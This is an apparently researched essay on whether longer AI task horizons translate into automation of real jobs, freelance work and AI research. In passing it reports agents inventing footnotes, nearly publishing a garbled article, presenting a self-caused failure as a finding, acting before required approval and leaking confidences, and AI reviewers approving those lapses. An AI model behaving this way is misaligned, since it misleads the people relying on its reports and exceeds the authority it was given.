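In February 2026, Ho tested AI on three tasks from his own work at Epoch AI. He chose tasks he expected to be fairly difficult for AI, without looking for the hardest ones, and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each.

Ho first asked Claude Code to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than 40 parameters. It quickly produced a working site, but many of the forecasts were far from the original's and some features were missing. He then gave Claude Opus 4.5 survey data and asked for the kind of article he writes. After two rounds of feedback and about forty comments, the article still had so many small errors that he would rather have started again.

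The third task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch AI's website and the newsletter platform Substack, a job that takes Ho about two hours. Claude struggled to copy and paste the text. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser with a built-in agent, copied the main text to Substack but invented the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

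| Task | Chance of success by the end of 2026 | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the website | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write the article | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Publish the article | 10% | Mid-2028 |

These are Ho's own forecasts. He based the website forecast partly on METR's trend and expected horizons to reach about a day by December, close to the 27 hours METR has since reported. For the publishing task, he considered the shorter but fast-growing horizons on screen-based work. He had no trend to extend for the article. He expected AI to take longer to learn to write it than to build the website, although he finds writing easier.

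Ho didn't expect to lose his job when AI could do all three tasks. For example, he prepares for podcast interviews by thinking of questions in advance. If AI became better at that, he would contribute by understanding the guest's answers and asking good follow-up questions. He expected to keep moving to new work like this for several years after 2029.

Epoch AI repeated the exercise on a larger scale in October. Its researchers gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

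Some of the errors were serious. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. A reader would have had to examine the set-up to find the mistake, so checking this kind of work takes a lot of effort. The newer models in Hong's November test also fell short.

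The researchers had to remove one task, making a basic chart, from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work, and its staff still do the rest.

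## Coordination and unwritten knowledge in organizations

Before Epoch AI could test models on its own work, its staff had to choose and describe 11 tasks. Nearly every test of agents starts this way. A common argument against rapid automation is that this step removes most of the job, because employers pay people largely for what a self-contained task leaves out, such as finding out who has a missing piece of information or noticing that a project's goal has changed. If so, agents could pass ever longer tests and still take over much less work than their time horizons suggest.

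### Local and tacit knowledge

*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), by the economist Friedrich Hayek, argues against central planning on the grounds that some knowledge is hard to hand over. A planner can collect scientific findings and statistics, Hayek wrote, but an economy also runs on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by filling steamers that would otherwise sail half empty. Such knowledge is spread among many people and soon goes out of date, so Hayek concluded that the person on the spot should decide, using prices as a guide to conditions elsewhere.

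The philosopher Michael Polanyi described a different obstacle in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). "We can know more than we can tell," he wrote. Hayek's shipper could tell a colleague which steamer has room if asked in time, but people who can pick out a familiar face among a thousand couldn't explain how they do it even with unlimited time.

David Autor, an economist at MIT, applied Polanyi's idea to automation in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014). Programmers had to state the rules of a task before a computer could follow them, so computers took over routine work such as bookkeeping, while people kept the work that needs judgment or common sense. Autor thought engineers could get around this limit by simplifying a machine's surroundings, as in warehouses laid out for robots, or by having the machine infer the rules from examples.

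Language models learn from examples, so Polanyi's obstacle is weaker for them than it was for ordinary software. A model can produce good prose without anyone having written down the rules for it. But it can learn this way only what its examples contain. Public text contains nothing about why a particular firm's largest customer hates phone calls, so Hayek's point about local knowledge still applies in full.

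### A month-long project

Suppose a company that supplies hospitals asks an analyst to "sort out the stock forecasts by the end of the month", a job of about 160 hours. In the first week, the figures from one warehouse make no sense. The warehouse manager explains that staff enter returned goods only on Fridays, which nobody wrote down because everyone there knows it. The analyst spends the second week building a forecasting model.

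In the third week, the finance director announces that cash is short, so the company now wants to hold less stock even if it sometimes runs out. The sales manager objects because she has promised two hospitals immediate delivery, and the analyst has to get her and the finance director to agree on which products to exempt. In the fourth week, the head of operations sends the draft back because it gives a single figure for each product. A single-figure forecast embarrassed him in front of the board last year, so he wants ranges, but he didn't think to say so until he saw the draft.

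An agent could probably do most of the second week's work alone. METR's curve gives an agent with a 27-hour horizon an 18 percent chance of completing a 160-hour task. But the curve assumes complete instructions, and nobody at the company could have written them on the first day.

METR's January caveat about self-contained tasks applies to a project like this one. METR's original study lists related differences between its tasks and real work. In the tasks, there is nobody to coordinate or compete with, the surroundings rarely change unless the agent changes them, and a single mistake seldom ruins the result. METR also rated its longer tasks on 16 such kinds of "messiness". Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved about as fast on those as on the tidier ones. That is some reason to expect progress on real projects too, though tasks without colleagues can't show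 how fast agents are getting better at working with colleagues.

### Insiders and outsiders on the same code

METR's comparison of outside contractors with its own staff is the most direct measurement of what local knowledge is worth. The issues came from the code METR uses for its analyses, and only four have times for both groups:

| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Difference | Contractor's score |
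|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a step that stops with a missing-file error | 5 min | 81 min | 76 min | 1 |
| Change how a statistical procedure weights its data | 20 min | 113 min | 93 min | 0.25 |
| Do one half of a two-part issue | 5 min | 69 min | 64 min | 1 |
| Add simple comments to ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 88 min | 0.75 |

A score of 1 means the maintainers could accept the work as it was, and 0.25 means it first needed changes.

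The contractors took between 64 and 93 minutes longer on every issue, including the one that took a maintainer four times as long as the others. This looks more like a fixed amount of time spent getting to know the code than a multiplier that applies to tasks of any length. In the invented office job, if every task takes an outsider 80 minutes longer, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would complete about 32 of the 40 hours of work, almost as many as if the missing context added no time. A multiplier of 5 to 18 would instead put the figure at 17 to 25 hours. Four issues are too few and too small to show which is closer to the truth, and the contractor who spent 113 minutes hadn't really finished.

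Kwa and colleagues define *context* as information that experienced employees use but that the task description omits and most outside experts don't know. For example, a maintainer may guess the cause of a bug from earlier bugs in the same program, or know that the organization would rather have a quick patch this week than a thorough repair.

Contractors often didn't know the software tools the project used. The AI models, which dated from 2024, knew the tools but struggled with the larger context of the code. In about 30 attempts, they never managed to add the comments to the ten files, a task a maintainer finished in five minutes. An agent and an outsider can therefore seem equally capable on average while failing at different tasks.

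When different maintainers scored the same solutions, their scores correlated at 88 to 91 percent, compared with 50 to 60 percent for contractors. The maintainers seem to have shared an unwritten standard for acceptable work that the contractors hadn't picked up.

### Experienced developers in their own code

If insiders have a lot of knowledge that AI lacks, AI should help them less than it helps other people. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) measured AI's effect on 16 developers with a great deal of local knowledge. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average, and each task was randomly assigned, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI. When AI was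 allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterward they still believed they had saved 20 percent. Economics experts had predicted savings of 39 percent, and machine learning experts 38 percent. Employees' impressions of how much time AI saves them are therefore poor evidence of the actual savings, at least when they know the work well.

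Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Two of them fit Hayek's and Polanyi's arguments. AI slowed developers more on issues they knew better, and the developers reported that it did not use important unwritten knowledge about the code. But the developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and they overused it because they expected too much of it. Some of these causes have little to do with local knowledge, and the trial was too small to measure how much each one contributed.

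*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up that began in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 projects.

| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
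| Follow-up, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Follow-up, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both new results are compatible with no effect, but METR (2026) thinks they probably understate how much AI helped. Some developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without, which would have shown a large saving. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

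METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless concludes that newer models probably speed developers up. The returning developers are the most interesting group because they know their code so well. If the estimate for them is roughly right, better tools turned a slowdown into a speedup within about a year. But the AI was assisting these developers, who could still supply whatever knowledge the AI lacked.

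METR has since tried giving all participants the same task, so that they can't keep tasks AI is good at out of the study. In its pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent eight hours speeding up a program that fine-tunes a model. Those using Claude Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as those using Claude Opus 4.6 did in eight. But a fixed task also prevents participants from using their local knowledge, so this design can't measure how much that knowledge matters.

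### Agents among simulated colleagues

Researchers have started to build simulated companies in which an agent has to deal with colleagues. An early example is TheAgentCompany, a software firm that *TheMCPCompany* (2025) extends. The agent uses the firm's chat and project-management software and gets information from employees played by language models. In most such tests, the colleagues mainly answer questions.

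*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent's coworkers goals and authority of their own. The agent spends a simulated day in one of 60 occupations, with work arriving by email, chat and calendar. The 100 tasks are technically easy, such as updating a schedule. The difficulty lies in dealing with people, because the agent has to get sign-off from the right person, keep some information from customers and hold off until a colleague has acted. The agent passes a task only if it meets all of that task's checks, and there are 566 checks across the 100 tasks.

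In one task, the agent is a programming director at a TV station, and a network broadcast displaces a local show. The agent has to rebuild the schedule, tell everyone affected and wait for the sales manager's written approval before offering the show's advertiser another slot. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the 11 models, did all of this in one of three attempts. In the other two, it offered the slot before getting approval. In one of these, it later tried to withdraw the offer, but the advertiser had already read it.

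Astra passed 68.2 percent of single attempts. It succeeded at least once in three attempts on 84 percent of tasks but all three times on only 50 percent. If its failures had been spread randomly across tasks, it would have succeeded all three times on about 32 percent, so the outcome depends partly on the task, as it does in METR's tests. An employer can't make up for the failures with retries, because a message to a customer or colleague takes effect as soon as it arrives.

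These scores understate how well agents would do on an average day at work, since the researchers kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed. The pattern across kinds of checks is more informative. A check is technical if the agent can pass it alone with what it was given, and organizational if the right action depends on the agent's relationship to other people. Barres and colleagues also had professionals do 27 of the tasks, some with an AI assistant.

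| Kind of check | Number | Average pass rate of agents | Agents' lead over professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 238 | 92.8% | 26 points |
| Organizational, apart from discretion | 254 | 76.3% | 21 points |
| Discretion and fairness | 74 | 61.3% | 1 point |

The comparison is unfair to the professionals, who were new to the company and worked against a clock that ran eight times faster than normal. It shows only that agents beat hurried newcomers at most of the work. Nobody has yet tested the agents against an employee with five years at the firm. Even against newcomers, the agents had no clear advantage in keeping confidences and treating colleagues fairly. Their most common failure on those checks was giving away a secret through the wording of their refusal to reveal it.

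Models may improve more slowly at discretion than at other skills. Giving a model more time to reason reduced its failures to take required actions by 30 percent, but reduced the forbidden actions it took by only 10 percent. Across 15 models, general capability correlated strongly with performance on most checks (0.87) but only weakly with keeping confidences (0.30). The second figure comes from just 36 checks, which are also the ones that human reviewers and the AI grader disagreed about most. If it holds up, an employer can't assume that a model with a longer task horizon will be more discreet.

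### Recording knowledge and reorganizing work

One reply to the argument from local knowledge is that a firm can record that knowledge. If a company keeps its messages, decisions and meeting transcripts, an agent can read in an hour what a new employee picks up over months. The agent would learn about the Friday returns at the hospital supplier as soon as someone mentioned them in writing.

CoworkerBench partly supports the reply. Every check in it relies on information the agent could have found, and agents did much better than people who had little time to read. But access to information was not enough. The rule about the advertiser was in a contract among the agent's own files, and agents still failed about 30 percent of the organizational checks. *Era by Eon* (2026) tests the same ability by hiding facts in the generated records of a company with 250 customers and 2,500 deals. The records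 are checked in advance to confirm that they contain the answer to each question.

Neither test can include tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense. Software generated the records in *Era by Eon*, and the colleagues in CoworkerBench are language models working from written roles and instructions, so all the knowledge in both tests already exists as text. Neither has a real counterpart to the head of operations who recognized a bad forecast only when he saw it.

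Another reply is that firms can reorganize their work so that agents need less local knowledge, much as engineers lay out a warehouse for robots. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think this is possible but slow. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they argue that its effects will be limited more by the speed of human and organizational change than by AI's capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) takes a similar view and compares AI to electricity and the internet.

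Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They ask how testing itself could become faster, and reject both the conclusion that AI therefore won't change much and the assumption that superintelligence will remove such obstacles. Their position allows for very large effects, but it implies that a forecast based on time horizons alone will put those effects too early.

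Data from software firms fit this position. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Both coding assistants and agents made programmers more productive at writing code, but the firms' software output rose by less. With agents, review was the obstacle, because reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision.

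However, that bottleneck may partly be due to the agents' limited capability. If more of the agents' code needs revision, a better agent would shorten the queue even at a firm that didn't change how it works. Individuals can also adapt quickly. By early 2026, some developers in METR's follow-up were choosing different kinds of tasks to suit the agents' strengths and working on something else while an agent ran. Adapting is harder for a firm because it also has to decide who approves the agents' work and who is responsible for mistakes.

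### Teams of agents

The most ambitious reply is that agents could replace whole organizations as well as individual employees. Coordination takes people a lot of effort, partly because the number of relationships grows much faster than the team. Ten people form 45 pairs, and 100 people form 4,950. A person who takes over someone else's work usually gets a short summary and a few conversations. A copy of a model has no career to protect and can start with the complete record of what another copy did.

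Researchers have only begun to test whether this makes teams of agents work better. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) scored models as teammates on a benchmark with 160 public tasks and 80 held back for evaluation. A model's general capability predicted much of its score, which suggests teamwork will improve as models do. But models of nearly equal capability differed by up to 11 points, so a firm can't choose agents for a team by their individual results alone.

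*Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026) comes closer to a team of copies, because all the agents in a group ran on the same model. Each agent predicted the results of its own mathematical functions and tried to raise its own score. The researchers mentioned a shared message board but didn't ask the agents to use it, and those based on leading models chose to communicate anyway. That removes one possible obstacle, the need to tell agents to communicate, but the task involved none of the conflicting interests that the analyst had to settle between finance and sales.

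CoworkerBench includes a small test of whether an agent does better when its coworkers run on the same model. Barres and colleagues repeated 30 tasks with three different models playing the coworkers, one of which was GPT-6.2 Astra. No agent's pass rate changed significantly, including that of the agent running on Astra. The coworkers had their own goals and could act only when the agent or the script prompted them, so a team of copies with a shared goal might still do better. So far, nobody has shown that copies of one model coordinate more efficiently than people do on the work of a real organization.

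Agents that think alike may also miss the same mistakes. Barres and colleagues showed five models the records of completed workdays and asked whether the agent had handled each day well. Four of the five objected to only 22 to 38 percent of the days that the benchmark's grader had failed. The models reviewed the two failed days at the TV station 30 times in all and approved them every time. In 19 of those reviews, they described the unapproved offer and found nothing wrong with it. Claude Fable 5.2 reasoned that the programming director had the authority to schedule the slot.

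AI review worked far better once the models were given written standards to apply. The benchmark's grader, a cheap model called DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, judged each day against the list of checks and agreed with the human reviewers' final verdict on 97.8 percent of its rulings. This is the best evidence so far that writing down what an organization expects can make agents more useful. But the researchers had to decide in advance what each situation required, and they needed 566 checks to cover 100 days of technically easy work.

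## Employment and freelance work while horizons grew

If agents are taking over work as their time horizons grow, clients and employers should be paying people to do less of it. Labor data can test this without anyone having to choose benchmark tasks. The losses should start with work made up of short, self-contained computer tasks and spread to longer projects as horizons grow.

Freelance platforms are a good place to look for early losses of work, because a client who no longer needs a freelancer can just not post the job, without dismissing anyone or reorganizing a department. In The Straits Times' *Automation is coming for the gig economy* (2026), the columnist Sarah O'Connor writes that 2026 has brought a reckoning for platforms such as Upwork and Fiverr, where companies buy well-defined projects like copywriting and graphic design.

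### Freelance contracts since ChatGPT

Early studies disagreed about how much freelance work ChatGPT displaced after its release in November 2022. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* describes a study of 1.4 million job postings from July 2021 to July 2023, in which postings for easily automated work fell 21 percent relative to postings for manual work. In a Brookings article, Hui and colleagues report that freelancers in occupations exposed to AI had only 2 percent fewer contracts and 5 percent lower earnings. Knowledge at Wharton describes a study of 312,143 freelancers in which total contracts and earnings held steady, but many new freelancers joined.

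These results conflict less than they appear to. Clients don't hire someone for every job they post, so postings can fall further than contracts. And if more freelancers share the same amount of work, each gets less on average.

In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) cover a much longer period. They counted the 2.26 million contracts won between January 2021 and March 2026 by 49,610 Upwork freelancers who had at least one contract in 2022. Each freelancer's line of work has an exposure score, the share of its tasks for which a language model alone could cut the time needed by at least half without loss of quality. Photography scores 0.02, accounting 0.20 and legal translation 0.80. They then compared how contracts changed after ChatGPT's release in more and less exposed lines of work.

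Contracts in the most exposed lines of work fell 7.0 percent relative to those in unexposed lines. The relative decline was 9.6 percent in the last four quarters of the data, which implies an average of about 6 percent over the preceding two and a half years. The decline was therefore less than four percentage points larger in the last four quarters, while the longest time horizons grew from about an hour to about 12 hours during those quarters.

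The true loss could be larger, because Siddiq and Zhang couldn't see freelancers who had closed their accounts. They also added one to every quarterly count before taking logarithms, which probably makes the percentage fall look smaller than it was. But some of the loss may come from competition with freelancers who started after 2022, whom the study leaves out. In Upwork's *Future Workforce Index 2026*, a survey of 2,400 skilled US knowledge workers, the share who freelance rose from 28 to 38 percent in a year. Upwork has an interest in reporting such growth, but if newcomers crowded into the exposed lines of work, established freelancers would have lost contracts there even if demand hadn't fallen.

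Siddiq and Zhang also found that in exposed work, clients began to choose freelancers less on education, experience and reputation and more on price, and that demand shifted toward cheaper freelancers. They suggest that clients expect AI to make different people's work more alike. If so, AI can hurt skilled freelancers without doing any job from start to finish.

But competition can't explain a fall in the number of jobs clients post. According to Huxiu (2026), a Chinese business news site, the data firm Vollna examined more than 2.2 million Upwork postings from 2025 and found declines in 11 of 12 main categories. Postings fell 32 percent in writing, 27 percent in IT and networking, and 20 percent in translation. Translation is the work most exposed to AI in Siddiq and Zhang's data, yet its postings fell less than IT's, so exposure is at best a rough guide to which work clients stop buying.

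### Small jobs and large ones

Siddiq and Zhang's main results count a $50 contract and a $5,000 contract equally, so they can't show whether losses began with small jobs. The platforms' own figures and Vollna's, which Huxiu collects, come closer:

| Market | Broad measure | Small or large work |
|---|---|---|
| Fiverr, year to the second quarter of 2026 | Active buyers down 21.9% | Clients completing projects of $1,000 or more up 13% |
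| Upwork, first half of 2026 | All postings down 19.1% | Entry-level postings down 29.3% |

Upwork's managers said in early 2026 that AI was noticeably reducing business from contracts of $500 or less. Business from small jobs seems to have fallen more than business from large ones, as we would expect if agents can automate short tasks before long ones.

The Upwork figures support this less strongly than they first appear. Entry-level jobs made up less than 9 percent of postings in 2025, so postings for more experienced people must have fallen by about 18 percent, accounting for roughly six sevenths of the total loss. "Entry-level" also describes the experience a client wants, not the length of the job. Part of the shift toward larger jobs is company strategy. Upwork (2026) said in its third-quarter results that it was following its plan as the platform moved "toward higher-value, more complex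 work and larger clients."

OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study released with Upwork on November 10, 2026, examines jobs where clients ask for AI. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) reports that fixed-price budgets were about 52 percent higher for these postings than for others in the same line of work and month. Posted hourly rates were only 1.5 percent higher, but hourly contracts involved about 41 percent more hours in their first 90 days. The budgets therefore seem to be larger mainly because the jobs are bigger.

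This would make sense if clients now do the small pieces themselves and hire people for larger combinations of tasks. But a job that involves connecting an AI system to a client's software may be bigger to begin with. The comparison also can't show whether long projects without AI are disappearing.

The $500 mark is close to what time horizons would suggest. Freelancers in the Remote Labor Index earned roughly $17 to $24 an hour, so a $500 contract is about 20 to 30 hours of work, and many of the affected contracts must have been much smaller. The longest horizon in early 2026 was about 12 hours. But the best agents then completed only about 4 percent of the index's projects to a professional standard, so they can't have been replacing most small contracts with equally good work.

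More likely, clients accept worse work. A café owner who once paid $80 for a poster may be happy with a weaker one that a chatbot makes in a minute, or may fix the chatbot's mistakes themselves. Freelancers can therefore lose work well before AI can match them, and the automation rate in the Remote Labor Index is a poor guide to how many contracts they will lose.

If horizons alone determined which jobs people lose, the losses should spread to more expensive projects. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the price below which people lose work would rise from $500 to $1,000 in less than four months and to $4,000 in about 11. There was no sign of this on Fiverr by mid-2026, when the number of clients with projects of $1,000 or more was growing.

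### Young workers and everyone else

The most detailed employment figures come from ADP, a US payroll company. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used ADP's records on millions of workers through June 2026 and found no economy-wide job losses. But employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment among their less exposed peers. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

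The researchers' summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), reports that employment in this age group fell about 11 percent in the most exposed two fifths of occupations between November 2022 and June 2026, and grew about 10 percent in the rest. These two changes make up roughly equal parts of the 19 percent gap, so it does not mean that nearly a fifth of these young workers lost their jobs. Most of the adjustment came from employers hiring fewer young people, not from more people leaving or losing jobs.

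A fall in hiring takes time to show up in total employment. Suppose a firm loses a tenth of its staff each year and normally replaces them all. If it cuts hiring by a fifth, it shrinks by only 2 percent a year, but people looking for a first job face fewer openings immediately. This is why any hiring slump hits young people hardest, whether or not AI caused it.

Critics have suggested other causes for the gap. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap remains after they account for firms' exposure to higher rates, and that it kept widening long after rates peaked. It also remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations.

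The 19 percent gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and some of the differences appeared before generative AI was in wide use. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. The researchers call their results descriptive and don't claim to know how much of the gap AI caused, so 19 percent is better read as a high estimate of AI's effect.

Even if AI caused the whole gap, employment changed far less than time horizons did. The gap grew from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026. Over roughly the same period, the longest horizons rose from about 2 hours to around 16 hours, the most METR could reliably measure. In the invented office job, that increase raises the work an agent would be expected to complete from 19 to 31 hours a week.

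The losses also fit the argument about unwritten knowledge at least as well as the one about task length. Young workers lost ground in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers gained in occupations that rely more on tacit knowledge. Junior employees may also do shorter, more clearly specified tasks than senior ones, but payroll records don't include task length.

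According to a policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), researchers using data other than ADP's have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in exposed jobs in the US and the UK, beginning in 2022. But ChatGPT came out at the end of November that year, so part of the decline may have started before employers could use it.

### Why the effects are smaller than horizons suggest

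The effects are small partly because agents with long horizons are very new. The first with a horizon of about 12 hours appeared in February 2026, one month before Siddiq and Zhang's data end and four months before the payroll data end. The studies therefore mostly measure the effects of AI that can do tasks of a few minutes or a few hours. Three other explanations could also account for the small effects, and they have different implications for what happens next.

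Slow adoption would mean that most job losses are still to come. Nearly half of US workers use AI in their jobs, according to GPA's *Researchers find no notable AI-related rise in unemployment* (2026), but handing an agent a day's work, unlike asking a chatbot for a draft, may require a firm to reorganize. The sharper decline on freelance platforms seems to support slow adoption as the explanation, since clients there have little to reorganize. But freelance jobs are also unusually self-contained, so the decline would look much the same if agents couldn't do the rest of an employee's job.

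If there is a gap between benchmark tasks and real jobs, the losses depend on agents gaining abilities that a time horizon doesn't measure. Clients are already paying people to make up for what AI can't do. Huxiu cites Upwork research in which projects that hire people to repair or finish AI-generated work grew 70 percent in a year. In software development, demand for such work was 8.3 times its 2023 level. The gap is the most convincing explanation for large freelance projects, because even the best agent on the Remote Labor Index fails more than four fifths of them.

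The remaining possibility is that AI saves a lot of labor but people buy more of the work because it gets cheaper. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) gives this as one reason why an occupation can grow even when AI can do many of its tasks. If each worker produces g times as much and the price falls in proportion, the number of workers needed changes by a factor of:

g^(ε − 1)

Here ε is the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price. Suppose AI doubles each worker's output, so g is 2. If ε is 0.5, the industry needs 29 percent fewer workers. If ε is 1, it needs the same number, and if ε is 1.5, it needs 41 percent more.

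Huxiu describes Marcus Grimm, a freelancer with more than 20 years' experience in marketing automation, who used AI to cut the time he spends on each client from 10 hours a week to 5. He went from about four clients to eight, still works about 40 hours a week, and charges some new clients 20 percent more. His case may not be typical, since Upwork chose to publicize it, and freelancers in his field can't all double their clients unless there are twice as many clients.

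Growing demand also protects workers only while people still help produce what is being sold. AI has made text much cheaper, so people probably consume more of it, but postings for writers still fell by 32 percent in 2025. If clients get the extra text straight from a chatbot, writers gain nothing from the demand for it.

Total employment can't separate these explanations, since all of them are compatible with a steady number of jobs. A better test would follow firms that have already handed work to agents and measure how many human hours go into each finished piece of work, including checking and repairs, along with how much the firms sell:

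| Explanation | Human hours per finished piece at firms using agents | Amount of work sold by those firms |
|---|---|---|
| Slow adoption | Fall sharply, but few firms use agents this way | Little change |
| Gap between benchmarks and jobs | Fall only slightly | Little change |
| Growing demand | Fall sharply | Rises enough to keep people busy |

A test would also have to compare the firms with their whole market, because a firm that cuts its prices can grow by taking customers from rivals. Chen and Stratton's study of software firms comes closest to such a test. It found that slow reviews held back the gains from faster coding, which suggests that gains on coding tasks don't fully carry over to the whole job, at least in software, where adoption is unusually far along. Similar records from law or accounting firms would show whether the same is true where fewer people have tried to hand over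 a whole day's work.

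## The case that long autonomous work is the key step to automating AI research

Longer horizons could matter more in AI research than in any other job. An agent that takes over an accountant's work does nothing to improve the next agent, but one that takes over an AI researcher's work could help build its own successor. People who expect this to happen soon often rely on an argument with five premises:

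1. AI researchers work on computers and can score much of what they produce.
2. Models already have most of the knowledge this work needs, but they lose the thread on long projects.
3. An agent that could carry a project for several weeks could therefore take over whole research projects.
4. A company could run thousands of copies of that agent.
5. The progress they made would lengthen horizons further.

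### Who makes the argument

Benjamin Todd made a short version of this case in 2025, the week METR published its first results. If the trend continued, agents would complete half of multi-week tasks by late 2028. Todd imagined giving every AI researcher a team of ten "digital engineers" who could each work alone for weeks. That could more than double the field's productivity and start a feedback loop. Agents wouldn't need horizons of years, because people could split a multi-year project into pieces lasting weeks or months. Todd also thought time was limited, because he expected growth in investment and computing power to slow around 2030 if AI couldn't do AI research by then.

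Kwa and colleagues were more cautious, concluding only that they couldn't rule out an AI with a one-month horizon, or 167 working hours, transforming society. New employees start to become useful after about a month, so an agent with that horizon might be able to learn its way around a company as they do. The researchers also cited Richard Ngo's argument that an AI able to outperform most experts who have a month for a task could found companies and make scientific discoveries. Their central forecast for a one-month horizon was mid-2029, or about 2027 if the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 continued. That growth did continue, and at the pace Kinniment and colleagues reported in November, a 27-hour horizon would reach 167 hours in September 2027.

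The scenario *AI 2027* puts more weight on what models lack. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, recalls that in 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo thought models were already very good at everything except "long-horizon agency", the ability to make progress over many steps by noticing mistakes, breaking a problem down and changing approaches that aren't working. Developers had done little training aimed at this ability, so Kokotajlo thought much more of it might be enough.

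Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the recent acceleration of research at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. This version of the argument starts from the speed of research instead of the length of tasks, and relies only on the feedback loop in the last premise.

### Premise 1: Computer work with a score

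AI researchers do nearly all their work on computers, but people disagree about how much of that work can be scored. Patel argues that a great deal of it can. In pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, researchers measure progress by how well the model predicts text it hasn't seen. Patel also suggests broader measures, such as how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game or how many open mathematical problems it solves. He expects improvements on one measure to carry over to others. For example, researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to translate text, and it turned out to be good at generating images too.

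Cindy Wu, whose objection Patel discusses, replies that someone has to define the measure first. She thinks most of the work of building general AI is turning a vague goal into a score that a model can't game. Patel points to a study he ran with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, which compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did, and the data had improved mainly because researchers got better at filtering it and at generating synthetic text. They didn't need to be experts in the text's subject matter to do this.

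This answers only part of Wu's objection. After pretraining a model, companies train it further on practice tasks, and they still pay experts in fields such as finance to design those tasks and define success. This business is already worth $10 billion, according to *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026). Todd saw a related risk for the whole argument. Training on scores may work well for one-hour tasks but stop working for long, messy ones, because good results are much harder to define. Newsroom America gives the example of choosing a new research direction.

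### Premise 2: Losing the thread

The best early evidence came from RE-Bench, METR's set of seven difficult AI research engineering tasks. According to Todd, in late 2024 agents beat human experts when both had two hours. After that point, the agents stopped improving while the experts kept getting better.

Kwa and colleagues found a similar weakness when they read failed runs on their own tasks. In 12 of 31 failures by a version of GPT-4, the agent kept repeating something that hadn't worked. OpenAI's later model o1 did this in only 2 of 32 failures, but it gave up too early in 16. Faulty reasoning or arithmetic explained 6 of GPT-4's failures and 7 of o1's. In most of the rest, the agent planned badly, got stuck or stopped.

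Later evidence is less clear on whether agents lose track of what they are doing during long tasks. Gus Hamilton's analysis of METR's data found that agents became less likely to fail as a task went on, although the risk fell faster for people. If agents were losing track, their risk should have risen. The analysis doesn't rule this out, however, because the runs that last longest may be the ones on easier tasks.

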